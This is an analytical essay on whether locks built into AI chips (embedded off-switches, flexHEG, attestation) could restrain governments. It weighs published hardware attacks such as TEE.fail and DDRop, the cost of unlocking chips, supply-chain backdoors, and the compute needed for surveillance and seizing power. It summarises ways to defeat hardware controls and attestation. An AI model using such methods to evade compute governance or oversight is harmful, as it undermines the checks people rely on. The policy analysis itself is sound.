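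States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its circuits and rewire them with a focused beam of ions. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a state that tampers with the chip's design or the factory that makes it.

No existing protection was designed to resist such a laboratory. Nvidia designed its protections for data centres where several customers share machines. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND also called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the hardware.

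Whether a state has to work in secret matters as much as its skill. The main opponent in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A state that openly breaks its own chips is the paper's more "ambitious" case. A would-be tyrant could be in either position. A president preparing a coup has to hide the work from inspectors, courts and foreign governments, but may not need to hide anything once the coup succeeds.

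### What researchers have broken

Trusted execution environments encrypt a server's memory so that someone who taps the wires sees only scrambled data. Intel's earlier version for personal computers had stronger protection against tampering with that memory, but it covered only 512 megabytes. To cover a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some of that protection, so the cloud company has to guard the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as a general trend towards protection that hardly slows the machine, even if it is weaker against physical attack.

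In 2025 several teams exploited this with inexpensive equipment. They put a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory and used it to observe or interfere with the traffic. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham spent less than €50 on theirs.

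TEE.fail matters most for AI because it worked against Nvidia's protections as well as Intel's and AMD's. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation reports, which let them forge reports for unprotected machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote customer checks the processor's report together with one from the AI chip. A forged processor report therefore undermines the AI chip's report too. The researchers passed Nvidia's check with a report from a different computer while the work ran unprotected.

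De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed the newest attack in September in *DDRop* (2026). The attack makes a server read old data as if it were new. On Intel's current system, this could let a machine running the attacker's own software pass as one running approved software. Earlier equipment for the same type of memory had to slow the server down, which made the attack easier to notice, but DDRop works at full speed. The Hacker News reports in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) that the team is also publishing its designs and code, so other attackers could build on them.

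| Attack | What it defeated | Access and cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel and AMD server protections, with older memory | Brief access to the motherboard, under €50 | Intel called it outside the protection offered and pointed to a stronger mode on newer chips |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel's attestation, with older memory | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel called it outside the protection offered |
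| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel, AMD and Nvidia protections, with current memory | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel's position did not change, and AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel and AMD protections, with current memory | One brief visit and control of the server's software, $159 in parts | The researchers coordinated disclosure with both companies |

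Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD said the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

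AMD treated a software attack differently. When researchers found a way for privileged software to read protected data inside AMD processors, the company listed the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, according to *SKYFALL*. Treating software and physical attacks differently makes commercial sense when a bank rents servers from a cloud company that guards its buildings. It doesn't help against a government that owns the data centre, because the guards work for the attacker. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by a government among the ways someone could install their device.

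After TEE.fail, some users began checking that their hardware was in a trusted data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. These remedies also assume that someone trustworthy controls the building.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an older AMD server chip derives its attestation keys. Attestation is supposed to stop an owner from passing off outdated firmware as current, but after this attack it could no longer do so on that generation of chips.

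Two older products failed in similar ways, because attackers found routes that avoided the strongest part of the defence. Banks keep important keys in security modules that wipe themselves if someone opens the casing. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, of Cambridge University, extracted keys from an IBM module without opening it, through a flaw in the commands its software accepted. IBM corrected the software. A year later Andrew Huang, a student at MIT, recovered a secret key from Microsoft's first Xbox by intercepting data passing between two of its chips. Microsoft changed the design of later consoles.

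### What one broken chip gives away

Defenders of hardware limits often reply that a state would have to break thousands of chips, not just one. Whether this is true depends on what the chip protects.

Model weights are especially vulnerable because an attacker needs to break only one chip to steal them. Under controlled deployment, every customer gets the same weights, with each copy encrypted for a particular chip. Once extracted, the weights can be used on any unrestricted hardware. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem on a blockchain system called Secret, whose machines all shared one master key. Access to one machine was enough to get the key and expose the whole network's confidential data.

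Attestation is in between. The key from one processor can sign false reports about other machines, but a careful inspector would keep a register of chips and expect each to answer with its own key. If 100,000 chips all used the same one, the inspector would notice. The attacker would then have to extract many keys or tamper with many servers. That might still be cheap. With eight AI chips to a server, 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers, and one DDRop device for each would cost about $2 million in parts. (Nvidia's newest racks use its own processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so an attacker could not assume that the same device would work on them.)

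The embedded off-switch is much less vulnerable than today's attestation because its main design stores no secret. Each block holds only a public key, so an attacker who cannot break the cryptography or steal the signing key has to alter or trick the circuits of every chip. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against relying on today's attestation to restrain a government, but they tell us much less about off-switches, which nobody has built.

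### How the defenders reply

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on a chip, each controlling something essential. In computer security an attacker usually has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to disable every block without damaging the logic it controls. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attempt to disable one works 99.9% of the time. The chance of disabling all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

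Petrie adds that the circuits on advanced chips are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can edit accurately. Designers could also put the security transistors right beside the ones that do useful work, so that an editing mistake would ruin the chip.

The arithmetic assumes that the blocks fail independently. If they all share a flawed design, the attacker may get past 10,000 as easily as one. To address this, Petrie proposes several kinds of block, with different layouts and security assumptions.

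Another defense is a casing that destroys the chip when someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne report that IBM and Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under an American government standard for such casings, and that nobody has publicly broken them. But the makers reveal little about how the devices work, and Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current casings. They say it is hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break.

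A casing can also fail if a secret held elsewhere gets out. In one design, opening the casing destroys a key that the chip needs to decrypt its own firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained that firmware once could revive every chip, and that one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Destroying the circuits instead avoids this weakness, but a false alarm would then ruin the owner's chip.

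In November 2026 AMD announced processors with a layer of sensors bonded to the back that stops the device from starting if someone removes or damages it. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* puts production in the first half of 2028. These are embedded processors for uses such as defence and industrial systems, not the large chips in AI data centres, which would need a layer that lets far more heat through. Still, AMD's product shows that a manufacturer will build this kind of defence into the chip package if buyers pay for it.

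Ansari would settle for detecting tampering rather than preventing it. Nuclear inspectors can make it hard for a country to hide that it has diverted uranium, even though they can't physically stop it from doing so. Similarly, inspectors could check AI chips against a register, examine seals and cut open a sample.

Suppose a government has secretly altered 5% of its 100,000 chips. If inspectors choose 60 at random and can recognise an altered chip, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 a chip, the sample costs $1.8 million. If the government has altered only 100 chips, or 0.1%, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance, at a cost of $90 million. Inspection therefore works well against a government trying to free much of its computing power, but badly against one that needs only a single small cluster.

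Inspection also works only if the government still lets inspectors in. Ansari's standard suits a treaty between states that can retaliate when they catch each other's violations. Evidence from inspections helps people living under an authoritarian ruler only while some court, parliament or army can still act on it.

### What it would cost to unlock 100,000 chips

The best test of the defenders' argument is how much it costs to bypass the restrictions on each chip. Suppose a state has 100,000 restricted chips worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. It builds a laboratory for $50 million and finds a bypass that takes $1,000 of work per chip. The total cost is $50 million + 100,000 × $1,000 = $150 million, or 5% of the chips' value, which is too little to deter any government.

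These figures are assumptions. No chip with an embedded off-switch exists, so nobody has published the cost of unlocking one. The table shows how the result changes with the work per chip, and compares the large stock with a group's stock of only 1,000 chips, worth $30 million.

| Work per chip | Cost of unlocking 100,000 chips | Share of their price | Cost of unlocking 1,000 chips | Share of their price |
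|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $150 million | 5% | $51 million | 170% |
| $10,000 | $1.05 billion | 35% | $60 million | 200% |
| $30,000 | $3.05 billion | 102% | $80 million | 267% |
| $100,000 | $10.05 billion | 335% | $150 million | 500% |

The cost of a laboratory for tampering with chips deters small groups, because they have few chips to spread it over. It hardly deters a state, which might already have the laboratory. Only the work needed to tamper with each chip can deter an attacker who has many of them.

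How expensive unlocking a chip must be to deter someone depends on their alternatives. A company that can comply with the rules for $500 a chip has no reason to spend $1,500 a chip on unlocking. A state compares unlocking with buying other chips. If it could buy equally fast, unrestricted chips on the black market for $45,000 each, unlocking the ones it has would save money as long as that cost less than about $44,500 per chip. If it could not buy any, it might pay far more. A ruler who expects to lose power or go to prison without the chips may not care about the price.

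Destroyed chips could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the engineers. If half the attempts triggered self-destruction, the state would lose 50,000 chips worth $1.5 billion, ten times what it had planned to spend, but it would keep the other 50,000. Even if 90% were destroyed, it would have 10,000 left, the smaller of Barnett's figures for training a leading model. It could also practise on a few hundred chips first.

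The time the work takes may deter a state more than its cost. A laboratory with 50 workstations running day and night would need 83 days to get through 100,000 chips at one hour per chip, or about 22 months at eight hours per chip. If licences lasted only a few days, the chips would stop long before the engineers had finished, and a new regime that depended on AI soldiers or officials would have to survive without most of its AI workforce.

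A plotter could avoid this gap by unlocking the chips in advance, but would have to do so in secret, while inspectors could still visit and officials could still refuse to help. The locks and inspections therefore support each other, and a lock that a state can eventually break may still be useful if it forces the plotter to start that early. The case for locks is much weaker against a police state that has ruled for decades, faces no inspections and can spend 22 months unlocking chips a few at a time.

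### Tampering before the chip is sold

A state that controls part of the supply chain might not have to break any finished chips, in which case the figures in the table would be irrelevant. It could alter the design, manufacture or packaging so that a hidden command opens the lock, and the change would reach the whole production run at almost no cost per chip.

Very few governments have this opportunity. The US government is best placed to pressure Nvidia, and the Chinese government could put similar pressure on Huawei. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to restrain the government of the country where AI is built, since that government would have the easiest access to the design. An authoritarian state that imports all its chips would have to infiltrate a foreign company or intercept shipments.

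The simplest version needs no hidden circuit. If a factory adds the guarantee processor or its casing after making the AI chip, someone could take some chips before that step. Petrie and Aarne note that this would be harder if the guarantee processor were part of the AI chip, because the factory would then print both together. The factory could still print a separate batch without the guarantee processor, so somebody would have to watch what it makes as well as what it ships.

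To find hidden changes, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to run the rules on a programmable chip, which has regular circuits and a configuration that anyone can inspect after manufacture. The scheme in which rival blocs each supply a processor could use three processors and follow the majority, so that two uncompromised ones could overrule one with a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne concede that adding processors could also give a single compromised supplier more ways to sabotage the chip.

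All these checks depend on outsiders getting a fair sample and a trustworthy design to compare it with. A manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep its designs secret even if it has nothing to hide. If a government keeps an unlocked batch off the register, inspectors who sample only its declared chips will learn nothing about that batch.

### If the cryptography fails

An attacker who could forge licences would not need to touch a chip. The main off-switch design checks signatures made with elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used method whose security rests on a mathematical problem believed to be very hard. Anyone who found a fast way to solve that problem could calculate the private key from the public one and issue valid licences for every chip that used that key. Petrie mentions quantum computers as one threat and allows that states may know of undisclosed weaknesses.

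The people a lock protects might therefore not know that it had weakened. A government that found a way to forge the signatures on AI chips might use it for months before the other key holders noticed, and that government could be one the locks were supposed to restrain.

Even after the weakness became known, the chips would be hard to repair. A company can usually replace a broken algorithm on its servers by changing software, but it can't do this for a chip with its public key wired into the circuit. Petrie chose fixed wiring to prevent an owner from substituting a different key. The circuit that checks the signature is also fixed, so the chip can't be switched to a new algorithm. Ansari notes the same problem in existing protected hardware, where the device may have to be replaced if a built-in method fails.

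Sony faced a smaller version of this problem with the PlayStation 3. In 2010 hackers found that the company had reused a number that should have been random each time it signed software, which let them calculate its private signing key. Sony could change its later software and newer consoles, but it could not replace the keys built into the consoles it had already sold. Replacing AI chips would require designing new ones and having buyers purchase them, which could take roughly four to eight years on Petrie and Aarne's estimates. During that time a government could keep running the chips whose locks had failed.

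The off-switch paper's main defence is again variety. Some blocks on each chip could use the newer algorithms, and others could use a secret key shared with the authoriser. If an attacker broke one algorithm and forged licences, the blocks that don't rely on that algorithm would still stop the chip. The authoriser could also use different signing keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a stolen key but not from a broken algorithm.

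Petrie sketches a block that uses no cryptography. At the factory, it receives a secret list of 10,000 random bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each time the block needs a licence, it requests the bits at 50 randomly chosen positions. After 100 licences, someone who had recorded every answer would know up to half the list but would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. That leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block allows one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

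This block avoids one weakness by storing a secret, which a laboratory could try to read. Using a different list for each block would at least force the laboratory to repeat the work thousands of times per chip. But the authoriser would have to keep copies of all the lists, and anyone who stole them could unlock all of these blocks without opening a chip.

Designers could instead make the keys and algorithms replaceable, as the flexHEG proposal does for its rules. Manufacturers could then repair a weakness within weeks if the update system remained secure. But anyone who controls the updates could also install their own key, so a state could take control of the chip by taking control of the people who approve its updates.

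## How much computing power do repression and a seizure of power need?

Even a chip that no government can unlock will restrain a ruler only if the ruler needs it. Surveillance takes so little computing power that a ministry could manage with old chips or gaming cards, while dominating other states may take more than any government has today. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI falls somewhere in between, but nobody knows exactly how much computing power it would take.

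### What surveillance runs on now

Governments were using AI for repression before the chips in this dispute existed. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend et al., 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes systems in more than a dozen countries. China's Sharp Eyes programme links over 200 million cameras. India's Central Monitoring System lets officials tap communications without going through the phone companies. Democracies have used such systems too, including the Netherlands, which secretly scored people for welfare fraud. Many such systems use what the paper calls "classical" machine learning, older statistical methods that ordinary computers can run.

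A government that doesn't mind arresting the wrong people can use inaccurate AI for repression. In Xinjiang, a police platform called IJOP combined data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints to flag "risky" people. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk, but that police had orders to follow the platform without question.

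The hardware was often ordinary as well. An Associated Press investigation found that Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, sold storage devices and cloud software to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, or to organisations that supplied the police with data. In 2019 Dell advertised an AI-powered laptop for Chinese police with "all-race recognition".

Language models have since taken over much of the reading. According to Ryan and colleagues, AI now does much of China's online censorship, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller firms. Baidu offers a version that runs on customers' own servers. People still handle satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the Party forbids, and in 2025 more than 3,000 recruitment companies supplied staff for this work. Prison authorities in Fujian have said they use DeepSeek, an open-weight Chinese model, to map prisoners' backgrounds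 and contacts and predict their behaviour.

Some police forces are moving the computing closer to the cameras. Security Today's *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system* describes departments that keep their old cameras and replace the servers behind them with "AI PCs", which analyse video on the spot and reduce cloud costs. A limit on large data centres would not affect these machines.

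Some evidence suggests that repression can require a lot of computing power. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) argues that a predictive system planned by the Chinese surveillance company Geedge needs "enormous compute", and that American export controls were beginning to hurt until Washington lifted them. Predicting a whole population's behavior may well take large training runs, which the controls disrupted. But police can do a great deal of harm with already trained models that only read and sort information.

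### Reading everyone's messages

This reading takes little computing power, as a rough estimate shows. Suppose a government wants a language model to read 10,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million people. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes, and 10,000 make about 7,500 English words. That would cover most people's messages, posts and searches, with room for some transcribed phone calls.

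Suppose also that the model has 30 billion active parameters, meaning that it uses 30 billion of its weights for each token. Each weight takes about two arithmetic operations, so the daily total is

100 million people × 10,000 tokens × 60 billion operations = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The speed in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic is about half that. If the chips achieve 30% of the 16-bit speed, each one does about 2.6 × 10^19 operations a day, and the job takes about 2,300 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $94 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips needed.

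These are all assumptions, and the estimate leaves out collecting the messages, transcribing calls and writing reports. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the estimate. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025.

| Change to the estimate | H100s needed | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | 0.13% |
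| A model ten times smaller | 230 | 0.01% |
| Chips that achieve 10% of their rated speed | 7,000 | 0.4% |
| A model ten times larger | 23,000 | 1.3% |
| 1.4 billion people, roughly China's population | 33,000 | 1.9% |
| Video from 100 million cameras instead of text | 2 million | 116% |

The basic estimate is about a quarter of Barnett's lower figure for training a leading model, and a fortieth of the higher one. Even the sixteen H100s a provincial police force could afford would be enough to read the messages of about 680,000 people.

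The last row uses the assumptions in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel, 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, imagined a model processing one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras, with 1,000 tokens per frame. He estimated that this would cost $30 billion a year and that the cost would fall tenfold annually. Video takes nearly 900 times as many tokens as the text, so a shortage of chips could constrain a government that wanted a language model to watch everything. Most governments would probably use a small program in each camera to discard footage of empty streets before the model processed it.

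A state needs very little computing power to read the records it already holds. American banks and other firms send the Treasury roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year, and officials read almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a single H100 chip could read a year's reports in about 19 days. David Bader, a computing professor, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans was once computationally impractical but is now trivial.

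A surveillance cluster of this size would also be hard to detect. At the power consumption Epoch AI reports for OpenAI, 2,300 H100s would draw about 2.5 megawatts, as much as 2,000 American homes. The chips wouldn't need to be in one place, because reading one person's messages doesn't depend on reading another's. A government could spread them over 146 sites, with sixteen chips each and no fast connections between sites. Limits on cluster size or on the links between chips would therefore do almost nothing to prevent this surveillance.

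A government would run short of police officers before it ran short of chips. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day, police would have 100,000 people to investigate. At an hour each, that would take 12,500 officers working eight-hour days. A model ten times larger could recheck the flagged messages for about 1% more computing, but officers would still have to investigate people in person.

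Reading everything doesn't always help censors. In November 2022, Chinese people protesting against covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to find, so more chips would hardly have helped them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, recounts how the protests spread nationwide and how Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation of its covid rules on 7 December.

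### Replacing soldiers and officials

An AI official has to do much more than read. It would have to plan, write, negotiate and check its own work all day, and nobody knows how much computing that takes at the level of a competent human. Suppose a ruler wants a million AI workers:

| Computing per AI worker | H100s for a million workers | Share of today's world total |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an H100 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
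| One H100 | 1 million | 5% |
| Ten H100s | 10 million | 50% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's world total of around 20 million H100s. A medium-sized state could afford the chips in the first row. Only the United States could come close to the number in the last row, and it would have to take over most of its own AI industry. A plotter may need far fewer workers if Davidson is right that a tenth of an army's AI could be enough, but the new regime would then need more workers to govern.

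The hardest part may be getting a good enough model. Part of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was that current AI is "nowhere near reliable enough", as Dario Amodei said in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026). If reliability is the obstacle, someone has to train a better model, which probably takes a frontier cluster. A company insider or a president who already has access to the best model needs only the chips to run it.

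Armies are already experimenting with AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* found that some Chinese military experts want to build DeepSeek into the whole chain of command, while some powerful institutions remain sceptical. A Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2025) found procurement notices and patents in which organisations linked to the Chinese military sought or used Huawei chips. Limits built into American chips would not apply to Huawei's.

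A register of data-centre hardware would presumably also leave out the chips in robots. A drone that relied on a distant data centre would be useless once an enemy jammed its radio, so it would probably carry its own processor, perhaps something like the chip in a self-driving car. Epoch AI leaves Nvidia's car chips out of its count of AI chips.

A ruler might also keep human officials and use AI to supervise them, which takes much less computing than replacing them. Ryan and colleagues describe a system in Shanghai that reviews prosecutors' decisions. If the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. This weakens an old safeguard, officials' ability to resist orders by quietly stalling, without replacing anyone. The system mostly reads case files, which the surveillance estimate suggests takes little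 computing.

### Dominating other states

To overpower other countries, a state has to stay ahead of them, so its computing power matters relative to theirs. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Epoch AI's later count of chips owned by Chinese companies gives China only a little over 5%. On these figures, the United States has about five to fourteen times as much as China.

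Training AI for a seizure of power could take an enormous amount of computing power. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* noted that the fictional company in *AI 2027* used about 4 × 10^28 operations to develop Agent-5, one of its most advanced systems. At the speed assumed for the surveillance estimate, that would take a million H100s more than four years and the 2,300 surveillance chips about 1,800 years. The number comes from a story, so it is only a rough guide, but a limit on large clusters would clearly affect an attempt to seize power far more than it would affect a police ministry.

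Researchers disagree about how fast a state could pull ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden stock of 1.5% of the world's chips would take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats the chips a state has declared as the greater risk. A country with large data centres could break the agreement, use them all for AI research and gain a dangerous lead before the other side decided what to do. A delay of days could be too long, and the state might have secretly disabled the off-switches beforehand.

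These two estimates are compatible because one is about a small secret stock and the other a large open one. Together they suggest that hardware limits are most useful against domination if they work quickly on large, publicly known data centres, and that a few thousand missing chips would matter much less.

### Chips without locks

No AI chip in use today has these locks. Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) that the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. Even on Petrie and Aarne's fastest schedule, the first locked chips would not ship until the end of 2027. If the growth continued, the world would by then have unlocked chips equivalent to about 130 million H100s.

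If growth then continued for another two years, those chips would make up only about 9% of the total. That is why people who worry about superintelligence are fairly relaxed about old hardware. But 9% of the total would still be 130 million, more than 50,000 times what the surveillance estimate calls for. The chips would wear out eventually, since Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, but a ministry could buy spares. (Smuggled chips and China's own production would add to its options.)

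Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records, and then recall some of them to add locks. They expect high coverage, because a few companies hold most of the chips. In a discussion of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The remaining 1% of today's total would equal 200,000 H100s, enough for more than 80 surveillance systems of the size estimated above. A government spying on its own citizens might not bother to hide its chips anyway.

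### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Anyone without access to data-centre chips could try to combine consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Scott Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but not in secret. Even with AI chips, the largest successful training run spread over many sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. At current growth rates, the computing power in consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s. If an AI boom made it grow faster, Plan A would consider taxing consumer chips or redesigning them so that they can't train AI.

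Gaming cards are a better option than phones. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025 and will be about five times as fast by 2035. In its simulation of a Chinese effort to stockpile gaming cards, the stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not the most advanced models. It would provide at most about a fifth of the computing power expected from China's own AI chips.

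Reading messages is much easier for gaming cards. If they were also a third as fast at inference, about 7,000 could replace the 2,300 H100s. A model with 30 billion total weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end card. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards from their scheme, and they accept that people could use the cards to run models and make small changes to those models.

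The opposing view is that even the most powerful AI will eventually need far less hardware. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, the researcher Steve Byrnes and the essay's own author have each estimated that a high-end home computer can probably run AI as generally capable as a person. One reason to take these estimates seriously is that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. The essay also cites a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to restrict hardware above 15,840 trillion operations a second, the equivalent of sixteen H100s. If a home computer is enough, even this strict limit is too loose.

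In the discussion of Plan A, a commenter replied that breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than frontier levels have been rare. The spending of the leading companies also suggests this. OpenAI increased its computing power about 17-fold in two years, which would be odd if its researchers knew how to get the same results on a desktop. But a single published method would be enough to undermine hardware constraints, and nobody could withdraw it.

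### Falling requirements and open weights

Slow, steady improvement may weaken the limits even without a breakthrough. An older forecast from CNAS, a Washington think tank, said the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance would fall a thousandfold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, near the bottom of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 for compute. For running models, Alexander says the price per token falls about 40-fold a year, while Patel says tenfold. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies cut their margins, so the number of chips needed probably falls more slowly.

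Better chips explain only a small part of this improvement. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so computing power per watt rose by roughly a third each year. Most of the improvement must come from better software, which old unlocked chips can also run.

If computing requirements fell tenfold a year, the rate Patel assumes for prices, the number of H100s needed to watch every camera would fall from 2 million to about 2,000 in three years. At threefold a year, the same drop would take a little over six years. A hardware limit that would constrain video surveillance today might therefore remain effective for no longer than it took to put in place.

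Open weights let a government use a model without training one. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* reported in February 2025 that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had put DeepSeek-R1 on its own government network and made it available to every department. Patel expects open models to match earlier frontier models by 2027 or 2028. In July 2026 Alexander predicted that they would catch up with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in six to twelve months, but he doubts that companies will keep releasing open models once training costs billions.

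Even a complete halt to open releases wouldn't protect people from the kinds of surveillance that need less computing power, because a ministry could train its own model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, so a 30-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The same 2,300 H100s could finish in about 45 days. A rule that forbids training runs above 10^26 operations would allow this one, which is far below the limit.

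### Governing only the frontier

FlexHEG's proponents accept much of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie and his co-authors, concedes that the system could probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI. The paper would leave the rest to conventional intelligence work, such as finding terrorists who try to use AI.

They have two replies to the objection that this makes the locks pointless. The first is that controlled deployment could keep frontier models on approved chips, so a police force with a warehouse of gaming cards would have no very good models to run on them. This would make it harder to replace officials with AI, which may need the best models. It would do much less to stop the police from using AI to read messages, because the models already in circulation are good enough for that.

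Aarne and Petrie make the other reply to the problem of falling compute requirements. They argue that improvements that let a small cluster do more also let a large one do more, so whoever has the most computing power should stay ahead and can use that lead to build defences against what everyone else can do. They conclude that it is enough to govern the frontier as it moves.

That answer works well if the danger is a terrorist group and the people with the most computing power are trying to stop it, but badly if the danger is the state. A Uyghur family has no large data centre to defend itself against the police, and the "AI supported intelligence agencies" that Aarne and Petrie rely on to catch misuse may be committing it themselves.

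The locks would therefore have to cover small groups of chips as well as large ones, and perhaps gaming cards too, to restrain surveillance. Aarne and Petrie advise against covering gaming cards. Recalling those already sold would be impractical, and they think the burden on ordinary buyers would outweigh the benefits of restricting new ones.
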